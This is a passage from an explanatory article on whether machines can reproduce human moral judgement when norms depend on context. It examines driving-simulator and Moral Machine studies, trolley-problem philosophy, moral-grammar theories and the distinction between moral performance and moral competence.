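# Whether machines can implement human-like moral judgement when norms depend on context and culture

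## What the question asks

Machine ethics studies machines whose decisions have moral stakes and what it would take for them to decide well. A self-driving car that cannot avoid a collision makes such a decision, and so does a care robot that must decide whether to tell relatives that its owner has not moved since morning. One proposal is to have these machines judge as people do. In July 2017 Leon Sütfeld, a researcher at Osnabrück University in Germany, made an unusually confident case for this, based on a driving-simulator study. He said in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had until then assumed that moral decisions depend strongly on context and that no algorithm could therefore describe them, but that his group had found "quite the opposite". A simple rule described what people did, and according to the release, machines could use such a rule too.

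The paper behind the release is more cautious. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, call moral judgement highly context-dependent and claim only that a simple model fits choices in unavoidable collisions. The bolder inference still deserves a close look, since it would apply to far more than cars. It runs like this, with the weak point of each step beside it:

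1. A simple rule predicts what people choose in situations with moral stakes. (Can fail, if the rule predicts badly. Data can settle this.)
2. What people choose shows what they judge to be right. (Can fail. Someone who thinks it wrong to eat meat may still order the burger.)
3. The rule that fits the situations researchers studied also fits other situations, because people's judgements do not shift with context. (Can fail, and most of the weight rests here.)
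4. A machine can apply any rule that is simple and fixed. (Fairly safe, so long as the machine can recognise whatever the rule mentions, such as a child or a promise.)
5. A machine that applies the rule which fits people's judgements thereby judges as people do. (Can fail, if judging takes more than arriving at the same answers.)
6. So a machine can implement human-like moral judgement.

Step 2 requires distinguishing moral judgement from moral choice. A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is right, wrong, permissible or required, while a moral choice is what a person does or selects when something moral is at stake, regardless of what they would say is right. Step 6 concerns only what a machine *can* do. To justify installing the rule in a car, one would also need the premise that machines ought to judge as people do, which no experiment on people's choices establishes.

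Sütfeld's remark also rests on the doubtful assumption that no algorithm can capture anything that depends strongly on context. The price of sending a parcel depends on its weight, its destination and how soon it has to arrive, and a post office computer can calculate it because a programmer made each of these an input. So a rule can fit people's choices even when those choices depend on context, and finding a rule that fits does not prove that context has no effect.

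If moral norms depend on context, the rules for applying them may not be simple. Suppose cases differ in 20 yes-or-no features. If every feature has a fixed weight and the verdict depends on the sum, a programmer needs only 20 weights and a threshold. But if the weight of one feature can depend on which others are present, which is called "feature interaction", the programmer may in the worst case need a separate entry for each of the 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Most of those combinations will never have come up. Human judgement presumably lies somewhere between these two extremes, and where it lies greatly affects how many examples a machine would need.

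### What would count as implementing it

"Implementing human-like moral judgement" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about whether it is possible often have different ones in mind.

The most modest version of the question is whether a machine can predict people's moral verdicts. Researchers gather verdicts on a set of cases, fit a model to some of them, and check how often its output matches the rest. The test cases resemble the cases used to fit the model because both come from the same pool.

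It is harder to match the verdicts people would reach in new cases that depend on something that never varied in the pool. Suppose the pool contains only stories about neighbours who lend each other tools and money. A model may match people on all of them and still have no basis for judging whether a widow may read her late husband's email. People can usually say something about such a case, though they may need time and may disagree. A machine that shared their judgement would have to be able to judge such cases too.

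The most demanding meaning is judging on the basis of the right considerations. A program that ranks patients for organ transplants might agree with a careful committee for years by using only postcodes, because the sickest patients in that region happen to live in the same few districts. Its rankings would be acceptable, but they would not be based on patients' need. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Language models, such as those behind current chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Haas and colleagues worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding any of it, which they call the facsimile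 problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky separated what a speaker knows of a language from how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion.

Competence matters in practice because the postcode program will go wrong as soon as the sick move house. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's account of the roadmap paper quotes its authors as saying that proof of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. The university gives organ allocation as an example of a decision that calls for such proof.

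Writers who define moral competence do not quite agree on what it consists of. Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object to tests that only check whether a model predicts verdicts. They list five abilities: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, saying what reasons those features give, combining the reasons into a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) lists four, from identifying the relevant facts to recommending an action, and allows the weighing in between to be done "with principles or without principles". Kilov and colleagues, however, define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. This difference decides whether a person who judges well case by case but could not state a principle counts as competent.

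Testers can't tell from a single verdict which considerations led to it, so they look for patterns across cases. For example, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) requires verdicts to stay the same when only the wording of a case changes and to be sensitive to changes in its morally relevant features.

Competence does not guarantee agreement with people either. If an irrelevant consideration sways most people in some type of case, a machine that judged by the right considerations would disagree with them.

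### Four kinds of context-dependence

Sütfeld spoke of context as though it were one thing. A verdict on an act can change for several quite different reasons.

Other features of the case can change the moral judgement. Missing a lunch that one promised to attend is wrong, but not if the reason was driving an injured cyclist to hospital. The relationship between the parties can also matter. A parent may send a ten-year-old to bed at eight, but a neighbour may not. The way someone presents the case can change the judgement even when the facts are the same. A customer who thinks it unfair to charge extra for paying by card may accept a discount for cash, even where the prices at the till are identical. Judgements can also differ between communities. People in one town may think it sensible to move an elderly mother into a care home, while people in another may see it as abandonment.

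We can write a moral verdict as a function V(f, r, p, c) of the features of the case, the relationship between the people involved, the presentation and the community. A finding about one of these factors doesn't settle how the others affect the verdict. An experiment that varies f while holding the rest fixed measures only V(f, r₀, p₀, c₀), for example verdicts about strangers, in one wording and one country. Even if those verdicts turn out to be a simple sum of fixed weights, the weights might be quite different for sisters, and an experiment that only tested cases about strangers can't show whether they are.

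Finding that two communities reach different verdicts does not show that either community's rule is complicated, because each might apply a simple rule with its own weights. A person whose verdict changes with the wording may have no settled view of the case, or may have one that the wording disturbs a little. An experiment that varies only the wording may not distinguish between these two possibilities.

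The kinds also differ in what people would want from a machine. A machine that took no account of the injured cyclist would judge badly, but one that treated the card surcharge and the cash discount alike would arguably judge better than the customer, though less like them.

### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the argument about moral rules uses a family of invented cases called the trolley problem. These are sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can avoid harm to one party only by harming another or failing to save them. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the original in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only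 by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases one person would die instead of five, but Foot assumed that most of us would tell the driver to steer towards the one man and would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

Her explanation was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure someone to help others, and the number of people he helps does not by itself justify that.

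The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson then changed the case so that this explanation no longer covered it. In the switch version, which *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) calls "Bystander at the Switch", the driver has fainted and a passer-by stands next to a switch that would send the trolley onto the side track. If the passer-by does nothing, he kills nobody but lets five people die. If killing one is worse than letting five die, he must leave the switch alone, but Thomson thinks he may throw it. In the footbridge version, someone stands on a bridge over the track next to a very large man whose body would stop the trolley if he fell in front of it. Everybody Thomson had asked about this case said it would be wrong to push him.

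In both versions, one person dies if the agent acts and five die if the agent does not. A value-of-life model gives each possible victim one number and predicts the choice from the difference, so it predicts the same choice in both versions. Anyone who approves of using the switch but condemns the push is responding to something besides who dies.

These two cases alone don't settle what that something is. The model might subtract a fixed penalty P for pushing a person. If each life has weight w, killing one person to save n would then become acceptable once w(n − 1) exceeds P, so a large enough crowd on the track would justify the push. Or the features might interact, so that lives saved count for less, or for nothing, when the agent saves them by pushing someone to his death. If they count for nothing, no crowd is large enough. Both accounts match the verdicts on the original pair, but their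 verdicts diverge as the number of people on the track rises.

Thomson's own account appeals to rights. The bystander takes a thing that already threatens five people and makes it threaten one instead, and turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anybody's rights. Toppling a man off a bridge does, even if he lands unhurt. Earlier in the paper she compares the bystander with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs, against his will. Everybody she asked said that the surgeon may not do it. Thomson rejects the familiar explanation that the surgeon would use the young man merely as a means, whereas the bystander does not use the man on the side track at all. Her reason is a variant of the switch case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the man on it keeps the trolley from reaching them. The bystander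 now needs the man there, just as the surgeon needs his donor, but Thomson still thinks he may turn the trolley. She admits that it is not clear to her why morality should let people redirect a threat in this way.

Eighteen years after Foot's paper, the best available rule had clauses about threats, means and rights, and it covered situations with two options and no uncertainty about the outcome. Smaller changes to the case introduce other kinds of context. The driver's role carries a responsibility for safety that a passer-by lacks, though Thomson thinks both may act. If the five are gangsters who tied the one man to the track hoping that someone would turn the trolley onto him, Thomson accepts that it might be better to let it hit the five.

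### How people judge and how they ought to judge

"Everybody I asked said that pushing him would be wrong" is a descriptive claim about how people judge, while "Pushing him would be wrong" is a normative claim about how one ought to judge or act. Thomson treats people's reactions as evidence about what is permissible, as is common in moral philosophy, but someone can accept the descriptive claim and still reject the normative one. For example, a councillor could accept a survey finding that nearly every motorist in a town thinks it fine to stop in a disabled parking bay for two minutes, and still think it wrong.

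A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a community expect one another to follow. Saying that a community has a certain norm describes the community but does not establish that anyone ought to comply, though the word "norm" can blur this distinction.

In the numbered argument, the claims about people's choices and judgements are descriptive. The extra premise, that machines ought to judge as people do, is normative. Sütfeld and colleagues assert a version of it for cars when they say that an ethical system for a given setting should follow the decisions people make in that setting. A critic could accept all their data and reject this claim, or accept the claim and doubt that the data come from the right setting.

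### The main positions

The positions below address different parts of the question, and several are compatible. For example, a particularist might think a machine could learn good judgement from examples, much as a child does.

- Defenders of simple models hold that in a narrow setting, such as an unavoidable collision, a rule that fits people's choices is good enough for a machine to use.
- Generalists hold that a set of general principles determines what is right in every case, which would leave a machine with the task of getting the principles and the facts right.
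- Particularists hold that what is right does not depend on there being such principles, because the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another.
- Optimists about language models hold that a system can learn from human text how verdicts shift with context, without anyone having to write the rules down.
- Those who insist on moral competence hold that matching people's verdicts is not enough unless the machine reaches them because of the considerations that make them acceptable.
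- Pluralists hold that reasonable communities live by different norms, so that whoever builds a machine for all of them has to decide whose norms it follows.
- Critics of imitation hold that human judgement contains prejudice and plain error, and that a machine should therefore answer to a better standard than what people happen to think.

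## The case from a simple model of choices in a driving simulator

The experiment behind Sütfeld's claim put participants in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Through a headset, they saw a suburban road running into fog. Two obstacles then emerged from the fog, one in each lane. The car had no brakes, and participants could only change lanes with the arrow keys until the car was about 15 metres from the obstacles. The screen went black just before the impact.

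Sütfeld and colleagues used 17 obstacles, including objects, animals, single people and groups, and added an empty lane as a control. Each participant drove nine trials with four seconds to decide and nine with one second. Most of the 105 participants were university students or visitors to a philosophy conference. The researchers excluded four people from the analysis, which left 101 people and 909 trials in each condition.

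### Three ways to predict the same choices

The authors used logistic choice models, which convert a score X into the probability that the driver takes the left lane and so hits whatever stands there:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−X))

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of 4 gives 98%. The three models differ in how they calculate X:

- Pairing model: X = c·w(pair) + s·w(start) + w(side)
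- Obstacle model: X = w(right obstacle) − w(left obstacle) + s·w(start) + w(side)
- Cluster model: X = w(right category) − w(left category) + s·w(start) + w(side)

The last two terms don't depend on the obstacles. The value of s is 1 or −1 depending on the lane in which the car started, so w(start) measures any tendency to stay in that lane or to switch. The weight w(side) measures a general preference for one lane.

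The pairing model has a separate weight for every pair of options, with c set to 1 or −1 according to which of the two is on the left. Eighteen options make 153 pairs, so the model has 155 parameters. The obstacle model gives each option a single number, its value of life, and needs only 20 parameters. The cluster model has seven, because it gives one number to each of five categories: the empty lane, objects, animals, people, and groups. An algorithm that merged obstacles which people spared about equally often produced exactly these categories from the four-second trials. (From the one-second trials it produced four less tidy ones, and the authors kept the original five so that they could compare the two conditions.)

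In the four-second condition, the obstacle model gives a boy a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. Ignoring the two lane terms, the difference of 0.64 implies a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.64)), or 65.5%, that a driver will spare the boy rather than the man. Because the model places all obstacles on a single scale, it cannot represent circular preferences. The pairing model allows them, and in the four-second condition it ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer, and the deer above the goat.

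The study compared the models by how well each predicted trials not used to fit it. It split the data into ten parts and predicted each part with the model fitted to the other nine. It also calculated the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which is k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L), where k is the number of parameters, n the number of trials and L the probability that the fitted model assigns to the choices people made. A lower BIC is better. A closer fit lowers it, while each parameter adds ln(n), or about 6.8 points for 909 trials.

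| Model | Parameters | BIC, 4 s | Accuracy, 4 s | BIC, 1 s | Accuracy, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 1349.1 | 89.3% | 1563.6 | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | 20 | 556.8 | 91.6% | 770.8 | 80.8% |
| Cluster | 7 | 497.2 | 91.2% | 691.4 | 80.5% |
| Cluster, starting lane only | 6 | 491.9 | 91.2% | 684.7 | 80.5% |
| Cluster, no lane terms | 5 | 499.8 | 86.4% | 679.1 | 82.3% |

The obstacle model beat the pairing model on both measures. The authors took this to confirm their main hypothesis, that one number per obstacle captures the pairwise choices. We can check this by removing the penalty for parameters from the BIC values. The pairing model then fits the four-second choices about 127 points better, but it uses 135 more parameters, and a parameter that captures only noise typically improves the fit by about one point. That is a rough guide when there are so few trials per parameter,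 but it suggests that the extra parameters captured little besides noise.

### The authors' case for putting such a model in a car

The obstacle model used a one-line rule and still predicted choices with an accuracy above 90%, which is high for behaviour that many people assume to be unpredictable. Sütfeld and colleagues think this simplicity would also help the public trust such a system, since anyone can read a list of values, which is hardly true of a neural network. The values can also be adjusted. Engineers can test a few obstacles and interpolate the values of the rest, and a legislature that objects to valuing a boy differently from a man can set the two values equal. The cluster model in effect already treats them as equal, and it predicts almost as well as the obstacle model.

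Sütfeld also argues against the alternative of categorical rules such as "always put humans before animals". His example, reported by Stephen Fleischfresser in *How self-driving cars could make moral decisions*, is a car that must either kill a dog for certain or take a 5% risk of mildly injuring a person. The categorical rule requires the car to run over the dog, which he thinks would be rather cruel. A value-of-life model could weigh each harm by its probability.

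In principle, a programmer could multiply the model's values by probabilities, but the experiment doesn't supply the numbers needed for this. The values in a logistic model show how reliably people chose one obstacle over another, not how much more they care about it. If everyone always spared the person and never the dog, the fitted difference would grow without limit, but that wouldn't show that people think a person is worth a thousand dogs. When participants had one second instead of four, the range of the values shrank by half, presumably because their choices became noisier rather than because they cared less about anyone's life. The programmer would also need to know how people trade certain harms against risky ones, which the paper lists as an open question.

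The paper's remaining argument concerns time pressure. In trials with one empty lane, hitting the only obstacle was almost certainly a slip, and participants did it in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds and in 12.0% when they had one. Real emergencies often allow less than a second and come without warning, so the paper argues that a machine's decisions may be largely preferable to a human's. This seems right, but it supports almost any algorithm that reacts quickly and reliably carries out its choice. It gives no particular reason to use values fitted to human choices.

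Slips like these also affect whether choices reveal judgements (step 2 of the argument in the press release). *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, a later simulator study, gives reflexes such as turning to the right as one possible reason why drivers' actions differ from their preferred ones. However, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, whose own experiment is described below, report additional data from the 2017 project in which drivers' decisions correlated strongly with how acceptable observers found them. In this narrow setting, it may therefore be fairly safe to infer judgements from choices, at least when people have a few seconds to decide.

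### What the accuracy shows

The authors expected distinctions within a category, such as people's ages, to matter. They rejected this hypothesis because five categories did as well as 18 separate values. The difference between 91.6% and 91.2% is four trials out of 909.

This makes the accuracy less impressive than it looks. A driver who puts people before animals and animals before objects will match the cluster model's predictions in most of the trials that compare categories, and few people would have doubted that most drivers do this. People would argue about trials with, say, one person in each lane, but the cluster model has no moral information about those. The version with the best BIC in the four-second condition gives the boy and the man the same value and predicts the choice between them only from the lane in which the car started. Adding the starting lane raised accuracy from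 86.4% to 91.2%, far more than separate values for all the obstacles did. The paper interprets the effect as reluctance to switch lanes, and its size (0.47) implies that a driver facing two equally valued obstacles stays in the same lane about 62% of the time.

The cluster model's better BIC score does not show that people value everyone in a category equally. Before BIC's penalty for extra parameters, the obstacle model fits the four-second choices about 29 points better with 13 more parameters, a larger improvement than noise would usually produce. The cluster model scores better only because the penalty for those parameters is about 89 points. The researchers expect that distinctions within categories would improve predictions if they had more data.

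Small numbers also limit what the comparison with the pairing model can show. The 909 trials cover 153 pairs, so each pair came up about six times, and a percentage estimated from six trials has a standard error of roughly 20 points. For example, the man's value is 2.12 and the woman's is 1.79, so the model predicts that drivers will hit the man 41.8% of the time. When the two met in the four-second condition, drivers hit the man in four cases out of five. This is only weak evidence against the one-number model, because if the true chance were 41.8%, four or more out of five would still happen about one time in ten. With one second to decide, drivers spared the man in four cases out of seven. The researchers suggest that people with time to think may have wanted to look good, and they rightly warn against making much of it. The same caution applies to their main result, because an experiment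 that can't distinguish 42% from 80% for a given pair can't rule out that many pairs deviate from the model.

The experiment could not have shown most of the ways in which the weight of one feature might depend on another, however many people took part. Obstacles differed only in type, such as a boy or a deer. The experiment did not vary whether a person had run into the road carelessly or was related to the driver, or how likely the collision was to kill.

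The study also pooled all the participants' choices. A 65.5% chance of sparing the boy could mean that each driver leans slightly towards sparing him, or that about two thirds of drivers would always spare him and the rest never would. Each obstacle usually appeared only once per person in each condition, so the data can't distinguish these possibilities. A machine that spared the boy at random 65.5% of the time might not behave like any of the drivers.

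The analysis excluded four participants. One had partly misunderstood the task. The other three had gone against the model's predictions in more than half of their trials, which is an awkward reason to exclude people from a study of how well the model predicts. These three may have confused hitting with sparing. Excluding them had little effect on the headline accuracy, which would have been about 89% even if all 27 of their four-second trials had contradicted the model. But if anyone in the sample judged by a different rule, it was most likely these three.

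### The same rule with fifteen million choices

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used a much larger dataset, with enough choices to detect interactions. They applied a logistic choice model to 15,226,477 decisions from the Moral Machine, an online survey that asks which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. The model adds up a value for every character on each side, then subtracts one penalty if saving that side means swerving and another if its members are crossing illegally. It has 22 parameters and predicted 75.6% of choices. They compared it with a neural network that had more than 3,000 parameters and could combine the features in any way that improved its predictions.

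On small samples the simple models did very well and the network did badly. The network overtook them only as the sample grew. So roughly what one would expect in the 2017 study, with a few hundred trials, is for a simple model to outperform the network whether or not people's choices contain interactions.

Agrawal and colleagues then looked for the dilemmas where the simple model and the network disagreed most. Many of these set a person crossing illegally against an animal crossing legally, with the car heading for the person. The two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between person and animal, so the model often predicted that people would let the car hit the person, but most people swerved. In one such dilemma, which 2,541 people answered, the model predicted that about 70% would make a choice that only 30% made. The penalty for crossing illegally seems to count for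 much less when the alternative to killing a person is killing an animal.

Another interaction involved children. Suppose the choice is between a girl and an old woman, and then a second woman joins each side. In a model that adds up values, the two newcomers cancel out and nothing changes. People responded roughly this way, except when the girl's side was crossing illegally. They then excused a child on her own more readily than a child with an adult, perhaps because the adult should have known better. A new experiment tested this with predictions registered in advance. Three of the four expected differences were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons expected to show no difference showed none.

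The network predicted 76.8% of choices correctly, and so did the simple model once the researchers had added the new principles and interactions by hand. That was only 1.2 percentage points better than before. Because people disagree, even predicting the majority choice in every dilemma would have scored only 80.4%, so simply adding up values already came fairly close to the maximum. But an average over 15 million choices hides the cases in which the model predicts the opposite of what the majority chose, and these matter because a car has to decide one case at a time. The improved model is still a readable set of rules, though the interactions made it longer.

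### A second simulator study

The Osnabrück group ran a related experiment that varied some of the factors the first had left out. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) analyses the choices of 189 of the 216 people tested, with an average age of 24. Participants again had four seconds to choose a lane in a virtual car with no brakes, but every obstacle was now one or more male figures, apart from a chasm in some trials. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) gives a more detailed breakdown of the same sample.

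The number of people at risk mattered most. When one man stood in one lane and two, four or six in the other, drivers hit the single man in 95.4% of trials. Putting him on a pavement, where German law forbids driving, made little difference: 85% still swerved onto the pavement to save two people, and about 92% did so to save three or more. Drivers also favoured the young. About 90% spared a child, whether the alternative was an adult or an old man. A kneeling adult, as short as the child, was spared somewhat more often than a standing one, and Bergmann and colleagues think drivers may have judged him more likely to be seriously injured.

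Faulhaber and colleagues conclude that people decide largely as utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. But Foot's tram driver also spares the larger group, and Foot explained that choice by a duty to do the least injury. No trial required drivers to push someone into danger, as the footbridge case does, so the results can't distinguish a utilitarian rule from one that also protects rights. Participants may also have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to spare the larger group.

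The pavement result is probably the best evidence in this research for Sütfeld's claim about context. The experiment changed something that could easily have mattered, and most people still made the same choice. Trials that combined the pavement with children gave results compatible with two independent effects, as a sum of fixed weights would. However, that check had only three types of trial, and nothing in the scene suggested that the people in the road were there through their own carelessness. Bergmann and colleagues call for studies that make such carelessness explicit.

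The age results fit a single scale of values less well. Drivers chose the child over the adult 90% of the time and the adult over the old man 72% of the time. In the obstacle model, these preferences correspond to differences in value of about 2.2 and 0.9. Together they make a difference of 3.1, which predicts that about 96% of drivers would choose the child over the old man. The actual figure was about 90%, which might mean that the values shift with the pairing. Another possible explanation is that a minority of drivers made mistakes or ignored age, which would keep the figure near 90% even if the other drivers' preferences were stronger.

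A larger discrepancy between the two studies is that the 2017 model predicted a 65.5% chance of sparing a boy rather than a man, but about 90% of drivers in the second experiment spared the child. In the earlier experiment, most of the evidence about the boy's value came from comparisons with animals, objects and so on, which are weak evidence of how he compares with a man. Perhaps age also stands out more when every obstacle is human. Either way, the boy's and the man's values from the first simulator would have predicted this choice poorly in the second, even though the two simulators had almost the same road and controls and came from the same institute. Step 3 of the argument, that a fitted rule carries over to other situations, requires the rule to work in situations that differ much more than these two simulators do.

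The second study also shows that pooling drivers' choices can hide differences between them. In some trials the driver could save a group only by steering into the chasm. The share who did so rose from 52% for a group of two to about 70% for groups of five or more. Bergmann and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that 39% sacrificed themselves every time, 20% never did, 17% switched once the group was large enough, and 24% followed no consistent pattern. So the smooth curve describes the average well, but only a minority of drivers became more willing to sacrifice themselves as the group grew.

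### From the paper to the headlines

The strong context-dependence that Sütfeld denied in the press release was the reason why Sütfeld and colleagues built a virtual road instead of asking about trolleys. They wanted decisions from the setting in which the machine would have to act. (Virtual reality may not have been essential: Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, found that traffic decisions differ little between headsets and written surveys.)

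Even within the experiment, the time allowed for a choice made a difference. A statistical test showed that the four-second and one-second choices needed separate sets of values (p = 0.037). The authors can't say whether this reflects different preferences or just more slips, but it is in some tension with a finding that context hardly matters.

A charitable reader could take the release to mean only that moral choices are regular enough for an algorithm to describe, at least in one kind of situation, and the paper supports that claim. The paper is less consistent about how to use this result. It calls value-of-life models "a viable solution for real world applications in self-driving cars" but also says that the study provides no finished model to install. In *Self Driving Cars Can Be Programmed To Make Moral Decisions*, an interview published in July 2017, Sütfeld described the work as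 a baseline for future research. He added that society would still have to decide whose judgement the cars should follow, and asked whether anyone can be an expert in ethics if our moral code rests mostly on intuition.

News coverage left out most of this caution. Business Standard's *Is your decision morally right?* reported that researchers had found, "in a first", that human ethical decisions can be implemented in machines. IFLScience suggested that driverless cars might soon compete with humans in moral sense. Peter König, one of the paper's authors, went nearly as far when he told Fleischfresser that "now we know how to implement human ethical decisions into machines", though he said it was still undecided whether machines should act like humans.

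If the paper is right that each setting needs its own data, the method extends to other machines far less easily than the headlines implied. A care robot that must decide whether to call its owner's relatives would need its own study, and so would a robot that hands out medicine. For each study, researchers would have to decide in advance which features to vary. They could keep that list short in the simulator because the car had two lanes and no brakes.

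## The case that general rules underlie moral judgement

The simulator studies chose their features separately for each setting. Machines that make moral judgements would be much easier to build if the same general rules applied in every setting and only the facts changed. Some psychologists and philosophers think human moral judgement works this way. On this view, context provides the input to fixed rules, much as a parcel's weight and destination are used to calculate its price.

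### Moral grammar

The best-known version of this view compares morality with language. People who grew up speaking English know that "a wooden big table" sounds wrong, though few could state the rule it breaks. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, propose that all humans likewise have a moral faculty, which produces verdicts from the causes and consequences of actions. They trace the idea to Adam Smith and the political philosopher John Rawls, and its logic to Chomsky's work on language.

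John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, made the idea more exact in *Universal moral grammar* (2007). He treats ordinary people as intuitive lawyers who know two legal rules without being aware of them. One prohibits intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent. The other is the principle of double effect, which may permit harm done for a greater good if the harm is a foreseen side effect and not the means. Mikhail thinks these two rules can explain an indefinitely large class of trolley problems.

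In simplified form, a described event leads to a verdict like this:

1. Split the description into events and put them in order.
2. Link the events by cause and effect.
3. Mark the events that harm or benefit someone.
4. Work out what the agent is aiming at, and trace the causal chain from the act to that aim. Any event on the chain is a means, while an event that branches off it is a side effect.
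5. Apply the rules. If harmful contact is one of the means, the act is intentional battery and the verdict is "forbidden". If the harm is only a side effect, weigh it against the good and look for a less harmful way to achieve the same thing.

The switch and the footbridge come apart at step 4:

- **Switch:** turn the trolley → it leaves the main track → the five live. (Side branch: it hits the man on the other track → he dies.)
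- **Footbridge:** push the man → the trolley hits him → it stops → the five live. (Side branch: he dies.)

One can tell the two apart by imagining the one man somewhere else. Turning the trolley would still save the five, but there would be nobody to push. It also matters that the rule concerns battery and not killing, because someone who pushed the man could honestly say they hoped he would survive, but not that they hoped the trolley would miss him.

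The same rules therefore permit one act and forbid the other, which a value-of-life model cannot do.

### Verdicts that people cannot explain

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, tested these cases on visitors to a website called the Moral Sense Test. About 5,000 people from 120 countries answered between September 2003 and January 2004, though roughly 84% of those in the main comparison were from the United States. The researchers compared only each person's answer to the first dilemma they saw, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. That left 2,646 people for the classic pair of cases and 2,612 for a new pair.

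They needed the new pair because the footbridge case differs from the switch case in several ways at once. Frank, the man on the footbridge, touches his victim and creates a new threat, while Denise, a passenger on the train, only redirects an existing one. In the new pair, both agents throw a switch. Ned diverts the train into a heavy man, whose body slows it enough for the five to escape, much as in Thomson's loop case. Oscar diverts it towards a heavy object, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object.

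| Agent | Act | Harm to the one man | Judged permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise | Turns the train | Side effect | 89% |
| Frank | Shoves a man off a bridge | Means | 11% |
| Ned | Throws a switch | Means | 56% |
| Oscar | Throws a switch | Side effect | 72% |

The 16-point gap between Ned and Oscar supports the idea that people distinguish means from side effects even when the physical act is identical, but it is much smaller than the 78-point gap between Denise and Frank. Ned uses a man's body to slow the train just as Frank does, yet five times as many people approve of Ned's act. A strict ban on intentional battery would forbid both acts. The figures fit better if using someone as a means is one of several factors that count against an act, along with others such as physical contact and starting a new threat. A rule that weighs these factors could still be general, but someone would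 have to work out how much each one counts.

The researchers then examined the reasons given by 597 people who had approved of Denise's act and condemned Frank's. They set aside 267 whose answers were blank or added assumptions to the story. The standard for the remaining 330 was very lenient. An answer passed if it named any factual difference between the cases and based the verdict on it, but 70% failed. Some people wrote that it was a gut feeling. Others counted lives in Denise's case and wrote that killing is wrong in Frank's, without explaining why the two principles did not apply to both cases. People who had read some moral philosophy did better, but only 41% of them passed.

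People found it even harder to explain the difference between Ned's case and Oscar's. Few people judged the two cases differently when they saw both in one sitting, so the researchers wrote to people who had seen only one and asked about the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 approved of Oscar's act and condemned Ned's. Only 23 of those 68 gave reasons that the researchers could use, and three people's reasons passed.

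Discarding these answers is a weakness of the study, because someone who says that a man's body can't stop a train has given a good reason to condemn Frank and not Denise. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people make up such assumptions because they can't account for their verdicts, but that may not be true of everyone. Still, even if all 267 discarded answers had been good explanations, about 39% of the 597 participants would have failed to give one.

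People can state only some of their moral principles. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, found that people generally cited the difference between acting and failing to act, and the difference that physical contact makes, but not the difference between means and side effects. A programmer who asked people for their rules would therefore miss some. Mikhail instead infers the rules from verdicts on carefully chosen cases, many taken from areas of law such as torts and contracts.

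The finding also complicates the definition of moral competence. Kilov and colleagues' definition includes the ability to state the reasons that the features of a case give. Most of the 330 people did not meet that standard, though as a group they drew a distinction that philosophers had defended for decades.

### Getting from a scene to its structure

A machine that applied moral grammar would need much more than the two rules. In the written dilemmas, readers learn who is where, what will stop the train and what Frank knows. A machine with cameras has to work this out, and it can fail even to recognise the people involved. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, describes a self-driving car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the street. Before the collision, the car kept switching its label for her between "vehicle",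 "person" and "other object".

Intentions are harder still, because a camera can't record them. Suppose a care robot locks its owner's bedroom door. Confining him is the means if the robot does this to stop him wandering off at night, but a side effect if it does so to keep out smoke from the kitchen. An observer would see the same action in both cases. Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, describes intentional action as a series of causal links between mental states, actions and outcomes, and notes that people's moral judgements are sensitive to all three. To judge someone else's conduct, a machine would therefore have to infer what that person believed and wanted.

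Judging its own plans should be easier for the robot. It can check whether locking the door would still serve its purpose if the owner were out, provided it has a sound model of cause and effect.

The grammar may also be partly circular. It uses moral rules only after it has classified the act. But *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues) reports six studies with 2,541 participants in which people's views of a rule's value and of the agent's character affected how they applied the rule. If the same holds for a label such as "battery", a machine may need some moral judgement before it can classify the act. However, these studies used cases in which the letter of a rule conflicts with deeper values, so simpler cases may not have this problem.

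### Rival explanations

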